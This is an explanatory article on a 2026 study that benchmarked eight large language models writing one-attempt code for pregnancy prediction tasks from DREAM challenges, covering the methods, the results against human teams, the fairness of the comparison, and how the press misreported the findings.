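# Reactions to the 2026 study of AI-written code for preterm birth prediction, and what it means for biomedical data science

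## What did the study ask AI to do?

In February 2026, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues published *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* in the journal *Cell Reports Medicine*. They took pregnancy-related prediction problems that human teams had already worked on in three open competitions and gave them to eight large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written requests, in this case by writing computer code. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Wayne State University in Detroit, ran that code and compared its predictions with those of the human entrants.

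### Preterm birth and gestational age

Preterm birth is birth before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 11% of babies worldwide are born that early, nearly 15 million a year, and that close to a million die. Survivors have higher rates of breathing problems, cerebral palsy and blindness. The risks are greatest after early preterm birth (before 32 weeks).

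Doctors have no reliable way to tell which pregnancies will end early, partly because preterm birth has many causes. In roughly a third of cases, doctors deliver the baby early on purpose because the mother has a condition such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) or the fetus has stopped growing properly. The rest begin spontaneously. According to *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* (Tarca, Pataki and colleagues, 2021), the two strongest warning signs of a spontaneous preterm birth are a short cervix on a mid-pregnancy ultrasound and a previous preterm birth. The second sign can't be used in a first pregnancy.

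Gestational age is how far a pregnancy has advanced, in weeks. It is usually counted from the woman's last menstrual period and sometimes corrected by ultrasound. If a nurse draws blood 140 days after the starting date, the gestational age is 140 / 7 = 20 weeks. DREAM Challenges, the group behind the competitions, explains on its page for entrants that the starting date depends on the woman's memory, and that ultrasound is costly and less accurate after the first trimester. A wrong date can lead to unnecessary interventions. These problems have led to interest in a "molecular clock", a laboratory test that would estimate gestational age from a biological sample.

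All three competitions supplied omics data, which are measurements of large numbers of molecules or microbes in one sample. One used gene activity, or how much RNA the cells in a blood sample have made from each gene. Another used DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes as a tissue develops and ages. The third used the vaginal microbiome, the kinds of bacteria in the vagina and their proportions.

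### How researchers train and score a prediction model

A prediction model is a formula that turns measurements into a guess. To train one, a researcher takes samples for which the answer is already known and has a program adjust the formula until its guesses come close to those answers. With omics data, a close fit is easy to get and can be misleading. The placental data in this study have about 360,000 measurements per sample and only about 2,000 training samples, so many measurements will track gestational age by coincidence. A formula that relies on these coincidences will fit its training data well but predict poorly for new patients, a problem called overfitting.

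Researchers normally hold back some of the data, called the test set, during training and use it only to score the finished model. If information from the test set gets into training (data leakage), the model scores better than it would on new data.

The study scores predictions of a number, such as gestational age, by root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better. If a model's guesses for three samples are off by 1, −1 and 2 weeks, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 1.41 weeks. This is a little above the plain average miss of 1.33 weeks because squaring makes big misses count for more.

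For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a birth was preterm, the study uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The model gives every pregnancy a risk score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random preterm case gets a higher score than a random term case. Suppose two preterm cases score 0.7 and 0.4, and three term cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.7 is higher than all three term scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The preterm case therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

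AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though the model would then rate every pregnancy as low-risk. RMSE, unlike AUROC, has no fixed value that corresponds to guessing. If nearly all the samples in a data set come from about the same week, someone who always guesses that week will get a low RMSE, so RMSEs from different data sets are hard to compare.

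### The three DREAM challenges

The competitions are part of a series called DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods). In a DREAM challenge, the organizers publish a question and a training set, teams from anywhere build models, and the organizers score the models on a test set whose answers the teams never see. Gustavo Stolovitzky, an author of the 2026 study, pioneered the format while at IBM. *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, UCSF's news release on the study (Gadye, 2026), reports that two of the study's senior authors also ran the pregnancy challenges. Marina Sirota of UCSF co-led the microbiome challenge, and Adi Tarca of Wayne State led the other two, so the people who set the LLMs' tasks knew these data sets well.

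**Blood.** This task came from a challenge that Adi Tarca and Roberto Romero, of the National Institutes of Health's Perinatology Research Branch, opened on 4 May 2019 with partners at IBM Research, UCSF, Stanford and the University of Colorado, according to Wayne State University's *WSU/PRB researchers lead preterm birth prediction challenge* (2019). Entrants had to predict gestational age at the blood draw from gene activity in the sample. The data covered 735 samples from 149 pregnancies, some healthy and some with complications. The organizers put 367 samples in the training set and 368 in the test set. They kept each woman's samples in the same set so that a model could not do well by learning the quirks of particular women. Each of the 87 teams could submit up to five sets of predictions, and the organizers kept the best. The LLM study did not use the challenge's second part, on predicting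 preterm birth from blood.

**Placenta.** The task in the Placental Clock Challenge, which DREAM Challenges lists under 3 June 2024, was to estimate gestational age from DNA methylation in the placenta. Models that do this, called placental clocks, already existed, and the better of the two that DREAM Challenges describes was off by 0.96 weeks on average. The organizers wanted greater accuracy because a placenta that looks older than its true age might be a sign of disease, and an inaccurate clock can't reliably detect that difference. According to *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* (Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues, 2025), the training data were 1,842 methylation profiles from public sources, and the test used 384 placentas that the organizers profiled themselves.

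**Vaginal microbiome.** Entrants in this challenge, which ran from 5 July to 16 September 2022, had to predict preterm birth and early preterm birth. The training data came from nine earlier studies, with 3,578 samples from 1,268 people, of whom 417 delivered preterm, including 170 before 32 weeks. Different laboratories read different regions of a single gene to identify bacteria, so the studies' raw results were not directly comparable. According to UCSF's *Predicting Early Deliveries*, one of the organizers wrote software that converted them to a common format.

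The microbiome test set was much smaller, with 331 samples from 148 pregnancies, drawn from two then-unpublished data sets. Sixty of those pregnancies, about 40%, ended preterm, compared with 11% in the general population. This higher rate doesn't distort the AUROC, which is calculated by comparing preterm cases with term cases pair by pair. The size of the early preterm group is a bigger concern. It has at most 13 cases, so moving one from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by at least 1/13, or about 0.08.

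### The four tasks

The researchers drew four tasks from these challenges and labeled them Q1, Q2, Q3A and Q3B. The sizes below are from the original competitions.

| Task | Data | What the model predicts | Training set | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Gene activity in blood | Gestational age at the blood draw | 367 samples | 368 samples | RMSE |
| Q2 | DNA methylation in the placenta | Gestational age | 1,842 placentas | 384 placentas | RMSE |
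| Q3A | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 37 weeks | 1,268 people | 148 pregnancies | AUROC |
| Q3B | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 32 weeks | 1,268 people | Samples from those pregnancies up to week 28 | AUROC |

The LLMs were given simpler microbiome tasks than the human entrants had faced. Many women in the challenge gave several samples during pregnancy, and the organizers also supplied measures such as the diversity of each bacterial community. To fit each task into one request, Sarwal and colleagues treated the data as a single time point per woman and described only the relative abundance of each microbe. This made the code easier to write but left out information that human entrants had used.

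### From prompt to score

Four of the eight LLMs were well-known commercial systems at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high (o3-mini on its high reasoning setting), DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The other four were Llama, Phi-4, Qwen and a "distilled" DeepSeek model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The researchers used some of the eight over the web and ran the smaller ones on their own computer.

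These models are old for the field. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, a comparison of the two companies' systems on China's medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini came out the same winter as R1. All eight models had been tested by July 2025, when the preprint of the pregnancy study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Predictive Modeling in Biomedical Research*, appeared. When the journal published the final paper, GPT-4o was 21 months old and R1 was almost 13 months old.

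Every LLM had to do every task twice, once in R and once in Python, the two programming languages that biologists use most for data analysis. That makes eight jobs per model. The prompts told the LLM

- what kind of data it was dealing with and where to find them,
- how many measurements each sample had,
- which outcome to predict,
- which samples were for training and which for testing,
- whether to report an RMSE or an AUROC.

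The code had to fit a model on the training set, apply it to the test set, calculate the score and graph the result. The LLM chose the statistical method, the software packages and any conversion the data might need. On the blood task, the code also had to download the data from the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive, and find the column of the accompanying records that held the gestational age. Gadye describes the typical prompt as "short but highly specialized". It was specialized in that someone who understood the data had already decided what to predict, which samples to use and how to judge the answer.

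The prompts were single-shot, meaning the LLM got one written request and returned one program, with no chance to run it, read an error message or try again. Human programmers almost never work like that, and neither do AI agents, which are LLM systems that run their own code and revise it over many steps. Sarwal and colleagues left agents to future work.

The researchers then ran every program on the same Linux server, where they had already installed all the packages that any of the LLMs had asked for. They made only two kinds of edits: they disabled lines that tried to install packages, so that every program ran in the same environment, and they added lines to working programs to save the raw predictions, which they needed for the paper's figures. They did not fix the LLMs' errors, so if an LLM misspelled a column name, its program crashed.

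In the DREAM challenges, the organizers kept the true answers for the test set to themselves. In this study, the programs calculated their own test scores, so they had to load those answers. Only the way the LLM had written the code kept the answers out of the training step, and checking for leakage meant reading the code.

Two of the authors, one an expert in R and the other in Python, went through the output and gave each job up to five points:

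- 1 point if the program loaded the data and put them in usable form;
- 2 points if it trained a model, applied it to the test set and calculated the score;
- 1 point if it drew the graph;
- 1 point if its accuracy came close to that of the best LLM-written model for the task, within 0.1 week of RMSE or 0.02 of AUROC.

Each LLM could score up to 5 points on each of eight tasks, for a maximum of 40. For example, a program that loads the microbiome data, trains a model and computes an AUROC 0.05 below the best one, but crashes while drawing the graph, scores 3 out of 5. Most of the points are for code that runs. Only one in five depends on accuracy, which is judged against the other LLMs, so a program could score all five with predictions of no use to a doctor if the other LLMs did no better.

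LLMs also give different answers to the same prompt. To see how much this mattered, the researchers sent the same prompts to o3-mini-high three more times. They tested the other seven models only once, so a model that failed might have succeeded on another attempt.

For each task, the researchers compared the most accurate LLM-written model with those of the median team (the middle-ranked human entrant) and the top team, using RMSE or AUROC on the test set rather than points. They also tested whether the gap between the best LLM-written model and the top team's was statistically significant. They called a gap significant when p was below 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than one time in twenty.

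## How well did the AI-written models do against the human teams?

The best LLM-written model beat the top human team on one of the four tasks, estimating gestational age from the placenta. On the other three, it did about as well as the median team. The median team is a low standard for the two preterm birth tasks, because its predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

| Task | Best LLM | Median team | Top team | p-value, best LLM against top team |
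|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age from blood (RMSE in weeks, lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | below 0.001 |
| Gestational age from placenta (RMSE in weeks, lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Preterm birth (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm birth (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

In their abstract, Sarwal and colleagues write that the top LLM-written models matched or exceeded the median team on all four tasks. The best LLM was slightly behind on two of them (5.42 against 5.4 weeks, and 0.57 against 0.58), but the differences are small enough that "matched" is fair. In the abstract of the July 2025 preprint, they had made the stronger claim that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams". This was true of one task in four, and the journal version dropped it.

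### How big the differences are

The winning margin on the placental task was 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours. To see whether luck could explain it, the researchers compared the two models' errors placenta by placenta and got a p-value of 0.02. The top team's lead on the blood task was much larger, at 0.92 weeks, or more than six days.

The best LLM-written model for preterm birth had an AUROC of 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the difference could be due to chance. If the model made one prediction for each of the 148 test pregnancies, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.66, which includes 0.5. For early preterm birth, which had at most 13 cases, the interval around the AUROC of 0.59 is wider, at about 0.42 to 0.76.

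On the preterm task, the top team's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the LLM's, which is a sizable gap. The p-value was 0.08 because the test set was too small to rule out chance, so it doesn't mean that the two tied.

The study's points system doesn't show how weak these microbiome models were. Twelve LLM-written programs ran successfully on the two microbiome tasks, and all 12 received the point for accuracy because they came close to the best LLM-written model, which itself performed close to the level of guessing.

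### Do the top-team scores match the original challenge?

Golob and colleagues, who ran the microbiome challenge, reported top AUROCs of 0.688 for preterm birth and 0.868 for early preterm birth. The 2026 paper gives 0.68 and 0.92. The figures for preterm birth are close, but those for early preterm birth differ by about 0.05.

Golob and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the test pregnancies, calculated an AUROC for each and reported the average. This may contribute to the difference but probably doesn't explain all of it, because such an average is usually close to the plain AUROC. A small change in which samples were counted might explain it, since there were so few early preterm cases. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss the mismatch. The mismatch makes little difference to the conclusion, because a top team at 0.868 would still be 0.28 ahead of the best LLM.

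UCSF had earlier reported the challenge's results as "up to 87% accuracy" for early preterm birth and "up to 69% accuracy" for preterm birth, but those numbers are AUROCs written as percentages. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it can be badly misleading when the outcome is rare. Golob and colleagues retested one of the two winning early preterm models without its information about when in pregnancy each sample was collected. The model predicted "no" for everyone, so it identified none of the early preterm births, yet its accuracy was 91% because about 91% of the women in the test set did not deliver that early. Its AUROC was still 0.844 because the women who delivered early tended to get higher risk scores, though none of those scores reached the threshold for a "yes".

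### Why a simple method could win on the placenta

The programs that beat the top team came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and both used ridge regression. This is a decades-old method for fitting a linear model, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

Each x is the methylation level at one site on the DNA, between 0 and 1, and each b is a weight that the program learns from the training data. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With so many more sites than training placentas, it will overfit, because endless combinations of weights match the training data perfectly. Ridge regression narrows the choice by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimizes

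sum of squared errors + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

where λ is a number that sets how heavily large weights count. Analysts usually choose λ by trying several values on parts of the training data that they have set aside.

Suppose two sites always rise and fall by the same amount, and a weight of 10 on the first site alone would fit the data. Weights of 5 and 5 would fit just as well, and so would 110 and −100. The penalties are 100λ, 50λ and 22,100λ, so ridge regression picks 5 and 5. If the laboratory then misreads the first site by 0.01 in a new placenta, the prediction moves by 0.05 weeks with a weight of 5, but by 1.1 weeks with a weight of 110, which is about the size of the winning model's typical error. Ridge regression spreads the weight over many sites that carry the same signal, so their individual errors partly cancel out.

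It also takes little computation, because the equations can be rearranged so that the program compares pairs of placentas instead of pairs of sites. The program then works with a table of 1,842 by 1,842 numbers instead of 360,000 by 360,000.

Sarwal and colleagues describe the top team's model as a multi-stage random forest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether methylation at a particular site is above 0.4. Forests are good at finding thresholds and combinations, but they are less suited to a signal that changes gradually and is spread thinly over thousands of sites, because each tree uses only some of the sites and approximates gradual change in steps.

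Placental age does seem to leave a gradual, widely spread signal, and researchers had already had success with linear models. *The association of prenatal ambient air pollution with placental epigenetic gestational age* describes the standard earlier clock as a weighted average of methylation at 558 sites. According to the review *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age*, earlier placental clocks had reached correlations above 0.95 with true gestational age. In *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression*, van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann (2025), another team in the 2024 challenge, found that a penalized linear model made smaller errors than a more flexible non-linear one.

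But the losing model may not have been a random forest. The winning team's preprint, *rplec* (2025), describes a three-stage model built with "elastic regression". This apparently means elastic net, which is ridge regression with a second penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the model uses only some of the sites. The preprint reports a test error of 1.245 weeks on 384 placentas, which is consistent with the 1.24 in the 2026 paper. Sufriyana confirms in the accompanying software package, also called *rplec*, that the model came first in the challenge. So this is almost certainly the model that the LLMs beat.

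If the team's description is right, GPT-4o's program beat a more elaborate linear model, not a forest. The human model used 10,433 sites. It first estimated age from normal pregnancies, then corrected the estimate for complications that lead to early delivery, and then corrected it again depending on the estimated age. GPT-4o's ridge model used every site it was given and learned from all the placentas in a single step. The extra sites may have helped, or errors may have built up across the human model's stages, but neither paper tests these explanations.

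The LLM-written model's lower overall error doesn't necessarily make it the better placental clock. A clock has to be reliable at every stage of pregnancy to pick out placentas that look too old. *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* reports that the challenge's models were better calibrated across pregnancy than existing clocks. Using these models, the organizers found that earlier reports of fast-aging placentas in preterm preeclampsia were probably artifacts of the older clocks. Sarwal and colleagues didn't run a similar check on the ridge model.

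### Two-thirds of the programs failed

The paper's headline completion rates, 14 of 16 tasks in R and 7 of 16 in Python, leave out the four LLMs that never produced a working program. With all eight included, the LLMs completed 21 of 64 tasks, or about a third.

| LLM | Completed in R | Completed in Python | Points out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 23 |
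| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 19 |
| The other four | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 each |

Qwen 2.5 Coder, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen were the four LLMs that failed every task, according to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*. o3-mini-high earned the most points because its code nearly always ran, but the best single result came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose models beat the top human team on the placental task.

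Most of the errors were mundane. Some programs tried to load software packages that don't exist. Others referred to columns that weren't in the data, didn't join the measurements to the records identifying each sample, or called a model-fitting function incorrectly. Every LLM failed the blood task in Python because none managed to download the data from the public archive and read the accompanying records correctly. The same step was easier in R. The manuals for Bioconductor, a well-known collection of R packages for biology, include example code for loading data from that archive, which the LLMs had probably seen in training.

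A user could fix many of these errors in minutes by pasting the error message back into the chat, but the study's rules didn't allow this. In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, Ma and Ji (2025) tested something closer to ordinary use. They had 33 graduate students at Duke University use OpenAI's o1 or o3 to work on six prediction problems from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The students could send the LLM as many messages as they liked, but only in plain language and without supplying any code themselves. The final code produced valid predictions in 95% of cases, and most solutions ranked between the 25th and 75th percentile of the human entrants.

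That comparison is loose, because the Kaggle data came as small, tidy tables and o1 and o3 were stronger than most of the LLMs in the pregnancy study. Still, it suggests that the result of 21 out of 64 reflects the one-attempt rule more than what someone could get from these systems if they could try again, at least for the four stronger LLMs.

Sarwal and colleagues ran o3-mini-high three more times and got the same completion rate as in the first run, 87.5%, or seven of eight tasks. Accuracy varied because the LLM used different kinds of model or tuned them differently between runs. The original score matched the average of the repeats for five of the seven completed tasks, was better for one and was worse for the other.

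### Was it a fair contest?

Not really, and the unfairness runs in both directions.

On the microbiome tasks, the human teams had the repeated samples and diversity measures that the prompts left out, along with a table giving the type of each bacterial community. Golob and colleagues examined eight of the best early preterm models and found that seven relied on the diversity measures and seven on the community types. They also tested models without information on when samples were taken. One of the two winning preterm models then scored 0.599, close to the best LLM's 0.57, but the other still scored 0.690.

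But the extra data probably don't explain the whole gap on early preterm birth. One of the eight models used only the amounts of different bacteria, sorted into broad groups, and did about as well as models that used much more data. The LLMs' programs also had data on bacterial amounts, and the best of them reached 0.59. However, they used a single time point per woman, which may have lowered their scores, and they may have had a different version of the bacterial data.

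On the blood and microbiome tasks, human teams also saw how each submission scored on the test set and could try again. They typically had three to five attempts in all, while each LLM had one. Ma and Ji's results suggest how much a second attempt can help. They had GPT-4o and two newer LLMs solve the six Kaggle problems, then told each one, in effect, that its answer wasn't good enough and to improve it. The second version was better in nearly 90% of cases, with an average gain of 11.5 percentile points.

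Making several attempts tends to raise the best score, even when nobody learns from the earlier ones. If five equally good models each have a true AUROC of 0.60, and luck typically moves a test score by 0.05 in either direction, the best of the five will score about 0.66 on average. The best score on its own therefore reflects luck as well as skill.

The same thing inflates the LLMs' results. Sarwal and colleagues picked the "best LLM" for each task by looking at the test-set scores, from three working programs on the blood task and six on each of the others. A researcher with a new data set and six programs wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. On the placental task, the winning programs were GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's Python versions. Both LLMs lost the accuracy point on the score sheet when they did the task in R, so their R versions were at least 0.1 weeks worse, enough to erase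 most of the 0.12-week margin over the top team.

The p-value of 0.02 doesn't account for this choice. A strict correction for choosing among six programs would multiply it by six, to 0.12, which is no longer significant. That correction is too harsh, since some of the programs made identical predictions and so weren't separate attempts. The top team was also picked for having the best test score of all the entrants, so its score reflects some luck too. The safest reading is that the best LLM-written model and the best human model dated placentas about equally well.

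The comparison with the median team is more lopsided because it matches the best LLM against a middling human team. On every task, at least half of the eight LLMs produced no predictions, so comparing the typical LLM with the typical team would have looked much worse for the LLMs.

The LLMs also had human help that is not reflected in the points. Gadye describes their prompts as "carefully phrased" to guide them to work as the DREAM teams had. By then, the researchers had also seen which approaches had worked.

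The conditions were most even on the placental task, where neither side saw test scores while building its models. If anything, the humans had an advantage, because the winning team had looked up public information about which training pregnancies had complications, and the prompts didn't mention it. The LLMs' only win came on this task, and the even conditions make it more convincing than the small margin alone would suggest.

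### Could the LLMs have seen the answers?

LLMs are trained on public text and code, and the DREAM challenges are public. If the winning solutions were in the training data, an LLM might have been repeating a known answer instead of working one out. Sarwal and colleagues don't test whether this happened.

Ma and Ji guarded against the problem by choosing competitions that Kaggle had posted in or after October 2023, when the training data for o1 and o3 ended, and by making the students turn off web search. The pregnancy study had no such safeguards, but the dates give some clues.

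The blood challenge is the most likely to have appeared in the LLMs' training data. Wayne State University announced its published results on 15 June 2021, years before any of these LLMs came out. The microbiome paper followed in December 2023, with the teams' code and data available online. The placental challenge is much more recent. It came a few weeks after GPT-4o's launch, and the winning team's preprint appeared in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after launch, so the dates don't fully rule out that its training data included something about the challenge.

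The LLMs only matched the median team on the blood task, whose solutions had been public the longest, and they won on the task whose solutions were newest. Copying would have produced the opposite pattern. The LLMs also won with a different, simpler model than the human winner's. The programs are unlikely to have contained memorized test answers, because each was only about a page long and a list of several hundred gestational ages would have been hard to miss.

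A weaker kind of exposure, through published methods, is much more likely. Papers on placental clocks built with penalized linear regression date back to at least 2019, and they could have led an LLM trained on them to try ridge regression. A human expert would draw on the same literature, so it's hard to call this cheating. But it does limit what we can learn from the result about new problems, where nobody has yet published a method that works.

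## How did the university and the press report the results?

Most of the news coverage reworked the press release that UCSF published on 17 February 2026, the day the paper came out. Only three outlets added much from the paper itself or from new interviews. The release got the broad result right, but some of its sentences were loosely worded, and several of those became clear errors when other outlets rewrote them.

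### How the story spread

UCSF published two versions of its text. On the university's website, Gadye compares teams of scientists with "a team of scientists paired with AI". The version for news services, *With the right prompts, AI chatbots analyze big data accurately* (2026), omits the words "a team of", leaving "Teams of scientists and scientists paired with AI". That phrase is easy to misread as meaning multiple teams on each side, and several outlets made that mistake.

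SciTechDaily's *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026) appeared the same day. It describes some teams working with human expertise alone and others with AI help. It also calls Tomiko Oskotsky a co-author, as the version for news services does, while UCSF's website uses "co-senior author". SciTechDaily therefore probably worked from the looser news-service version.

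Gadye had written that AI did better than the human teams "in some cases". SciTechDaily kept this qualification in the article but dropped it from the headline. In the summary at the top, it said that the AI tools "stunned researchers" and called the result a breakthrough. Neither description appears in the release, but the byline credits UCSF, so readers could easily take both for the university's own words.

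Digital Journal's *Generative AI beats human research teams for analysing pregnancy data* and TUN's *AI Chatbots Help Predict Preterm Birth From Big Data in Minutes*, both undated, are also rewrites of the release. Both repeat its small error of expanding DREAM as "Dialogue on Reverse Engineering" instead of "Dialogue for". The European Animal Research Association's *AI chatbots aid pregnancy big data analysis* (2026), a summary of a few paragraphs, appeared around 23 February. It names three of the LLMs, so its writer had looked a little further than the release, but it omits o3-mini-high, which had the highest score.

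The remaining three articles contain more material of their own. ScienceBlog's *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately* takes its headline from the version for news services but most of its detail from the paper. The financial blog ZeroHedge also used the paper. Its article survives as a repost dated 23 February, Awesome Capital's *AI Beats Human Research Teams At Crunching Medical Data* (2026). Live Science published later and interviewed Marina Sirota and three researchers from outside the study.

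| Article | Date in 2026 | Main source | Compares AI with the median team? | Reports the top teams' lead on three tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadye (UCSF release) | 17 February | The study team | No | No |
| SciTechDaily | 17 February | Release | No | No |
| European Animal Research Association | About 23 February | Release | No | No |
| Awesome Capital (ZeroHedge repost) | 23 February | Paper | Yes | Partly |
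| Live Science | After February | Paper and interviews | No | No |
| ScienceBlog | Undated | Paper and release | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Journal | Undated | Release | No | No |
| TUN | Undated | Release | No | No |

To their credit, all eight articles report that only half of the LLMs produced working code. But none gives an AUROC for preterm birth, so readers could not learn from them that the predictions were close to guessing.

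ScienceBlog's account is the closest to the paper. It reports that the best LLM-written models matched or beat the median team, but that the top human teams stayed ahead on three of the four tasks. It gives both error figures for the placental task and explains that human entrants had extra data and could submit several models and keep the best. ZeroHedge has a much more triumphant headline, but its text is also better than most. It includes the median comparison and warns that the same prompt can produce different models on different days.

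### Did AI predict preterm birth as well as experts?

Another article from the day of the release was headlined *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026). The headline is true only if "expert data teams" means the median team, which barely beat chance. The top team did far better than the chatbots at predicting early preterm birth.

In the first sentence of the release, Gadye writes that AI sometimes did better than the human teams, and in the second he describes the shared task as predicting preterm birth. Together, the sentences suggest that AI won at predicting preterm birth, but its one win over a top team was at estimating gestational age from the placenta. The release explains further down that the blood and placental data were for dating pregnancies, but a hurried reader will already have the wrong idea by then.

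SciTechDaily reported the suggestion as fact, writing in its summary that AI tools build accurate preterm birth models and sometimes outperform human teams. The closest the paper comes to showing that AI outperformed humans is the best LLM's lead of 0.01 over the median team on early preterm birth, which is far too small to be meaningful.

The European Animal Research Association reported that the chatbots predicted "birth dates", but none of the tasks involved predicting a birth date. Suppose a model correctly estimates from a blood sample that a woman is 20 weeks pregnant. Her due date, by the usual count of 40 weeks, is 20 weeks away, but she might deliver in 13 weeks or in 21, and the estimate would still be correct. The microbiome models scored each woman's risk of delivering before 37 weeks or before 32.

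### Did four of the eight LLMs equal the human teams?

Gadye writes that four of the eight LLMs produced usable code, which is correct, and also that four of the eight produced models that performed as well as those of the DREAM teams. Most of the rewrites repeat both claims.

Sarwal and colleagues compared only the best LLM-written model for each task with the human teams' models, so they didn't count how many LLMs equaled the teams. The second claim also has a problem, because their score sheet shows that Gemini failed both gestational age tasks in both programming languages and so had no predictions to compare on half of the tasks.

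It is reasonably accurate to say that the four LLMs roughly matched a middling human team on most of the tasks they finished. On the blood task, Sarwal and colleagues report that three LLMs had an error of 5.4 weeks, the same as the median team. On the microbiome tasks, every program that ran scored within 0.02 of the best one, so none scored below about 0.55 for preterm birth or 0.57 for early preterm birth. The phrase "as well as the DREAM teams" doesn't tell readers that the comparison is with a middling team rather than a winning one, or that it covers only tasks the LLMs finished.

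### What "no human input" leaves out

According to Gadye, the LLMs built their algorithms "with no human input". That claim is hard to reconcile with the release's next paragraph, about the carefully phrased prompts.

The rewrites mostly improved on this. SciTechDaily wrote that the LLMs had no human coding support, and Digital Journal wrote that they worked without direct human coding. Both descriptions are close to what happened. TUN erred slightly in the other direction by reporting that no human edited the code. The researchers made minor edits, though they did not correct the LLMs' mistakes.

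Much of the human input came before anyone wrote a prompt. Sarwal and colleagues note that the data sets had no missing values for the LLMs to handle, and Sirota told Live Science that the data began "in good shape", in tables that an AI system could easily read. With health data, someone usually has to decide first what to do about blank entries, mislabeled samples and laboratories that measured the same thing in different ways. The challenge organizers had done much of this work for the microbiome data years earlier. Sirota thinks that generative AI can speed up the cleaning too, but this study didn't try it.

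### Did human and AI teams compete side by side?

The human teams entered challenges that opened in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and Sarwal and colleagues later compared the LLMs' results with the recorded scores. The study did not divide scientists into groups with and without AI.

Press coverage would have given many readers the wrong idea of how the study compared AI with humans. TUN calls the study a "head-to-head test". Digital Journal describes researchers assigning identical tasks to different groups, some using AI and some not. B2B News' *Medical research productivity upgraded by generative AI, study says* (2026) gives a similar account and also wrongly names the investigators at UCSF and Wayne State as the humans whose models AI equaled. Those investigators ran the AI side of the comparison, while the human models came from the competition's entrants, who worked all over the world.

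This matters more than a mix-up over dates, because a side-by-side trial would measure something different. In such a trial, researchers might give an LLM to 20 of 40 graduate students, chosen at random, and score everyone's models on the same hidden test set. The difference in scores would show how much the LLM had helped. The pregnancy study had no randomly assigned control group. It measured how good a program is when an LLM writes it in one attempt and nobody corrects it. The results can't support the claim, implied by several of these articles, that scientists with AI do better than scientists without it.

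The tasks weren't identical either, since the LLMs got a simplified version of the microbiome data.

### What did the two junior researchers do?

The release prominently features Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a student at Huron High School in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Gadye writes that "even a junior research duo" made viable prediction models with AI assistance, and that the pair could run the experiments, check them and submit a paper within months.

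Both students made real contributions. They are the first two of the paper's 12 authors, and the public copy of the code is in Victor Tarca's account on GitHub, a website for sharing software. But the paper's statement of author contributions describes a larger team with a fairly conventional division of labor:

- Sirota, Oskotsky and Adi Tarca conceived the study.
- Those three, Gaurav Bhatti and Gustavo Stolovitzky worked out the methods.
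- Sarwal, Victor Tarca and Claire Dubin carried out the investigation.
- Seven authors, including both students, wrote the first draft.
- Five senior authors supervised.

Dubin, the third investigator, appears in the release only in the list of authors. The statement has no entry for writing the prompts, an unfortunate omission because they contained much of the expertise. If the students wrote them alone, the study is better evidence of what beginners can do than if Adi Tarca, who had run two of the challenges, told them what to include.

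The students carried out much of the experiment, but experienced researchers had chosen the problems, designed the test and stayed involved throughout. The paper doesn't report how far the students would have got without an LLM, or on a problem that nobody had framed for them.

Sirota told Live Science that the junior scientists' effectiveness "truly inspired and amazed me". This is a supervisor's impression rather than a measurement, though Sirota has supervised enough students to give it some weight. It is also the only report of amazement in these articles that has a source. Neither the release nor the paper contains a basis for SciTechDaily's "stunned researchers" or the ZeroHedge article's remark that the placental result surprised the researchers.

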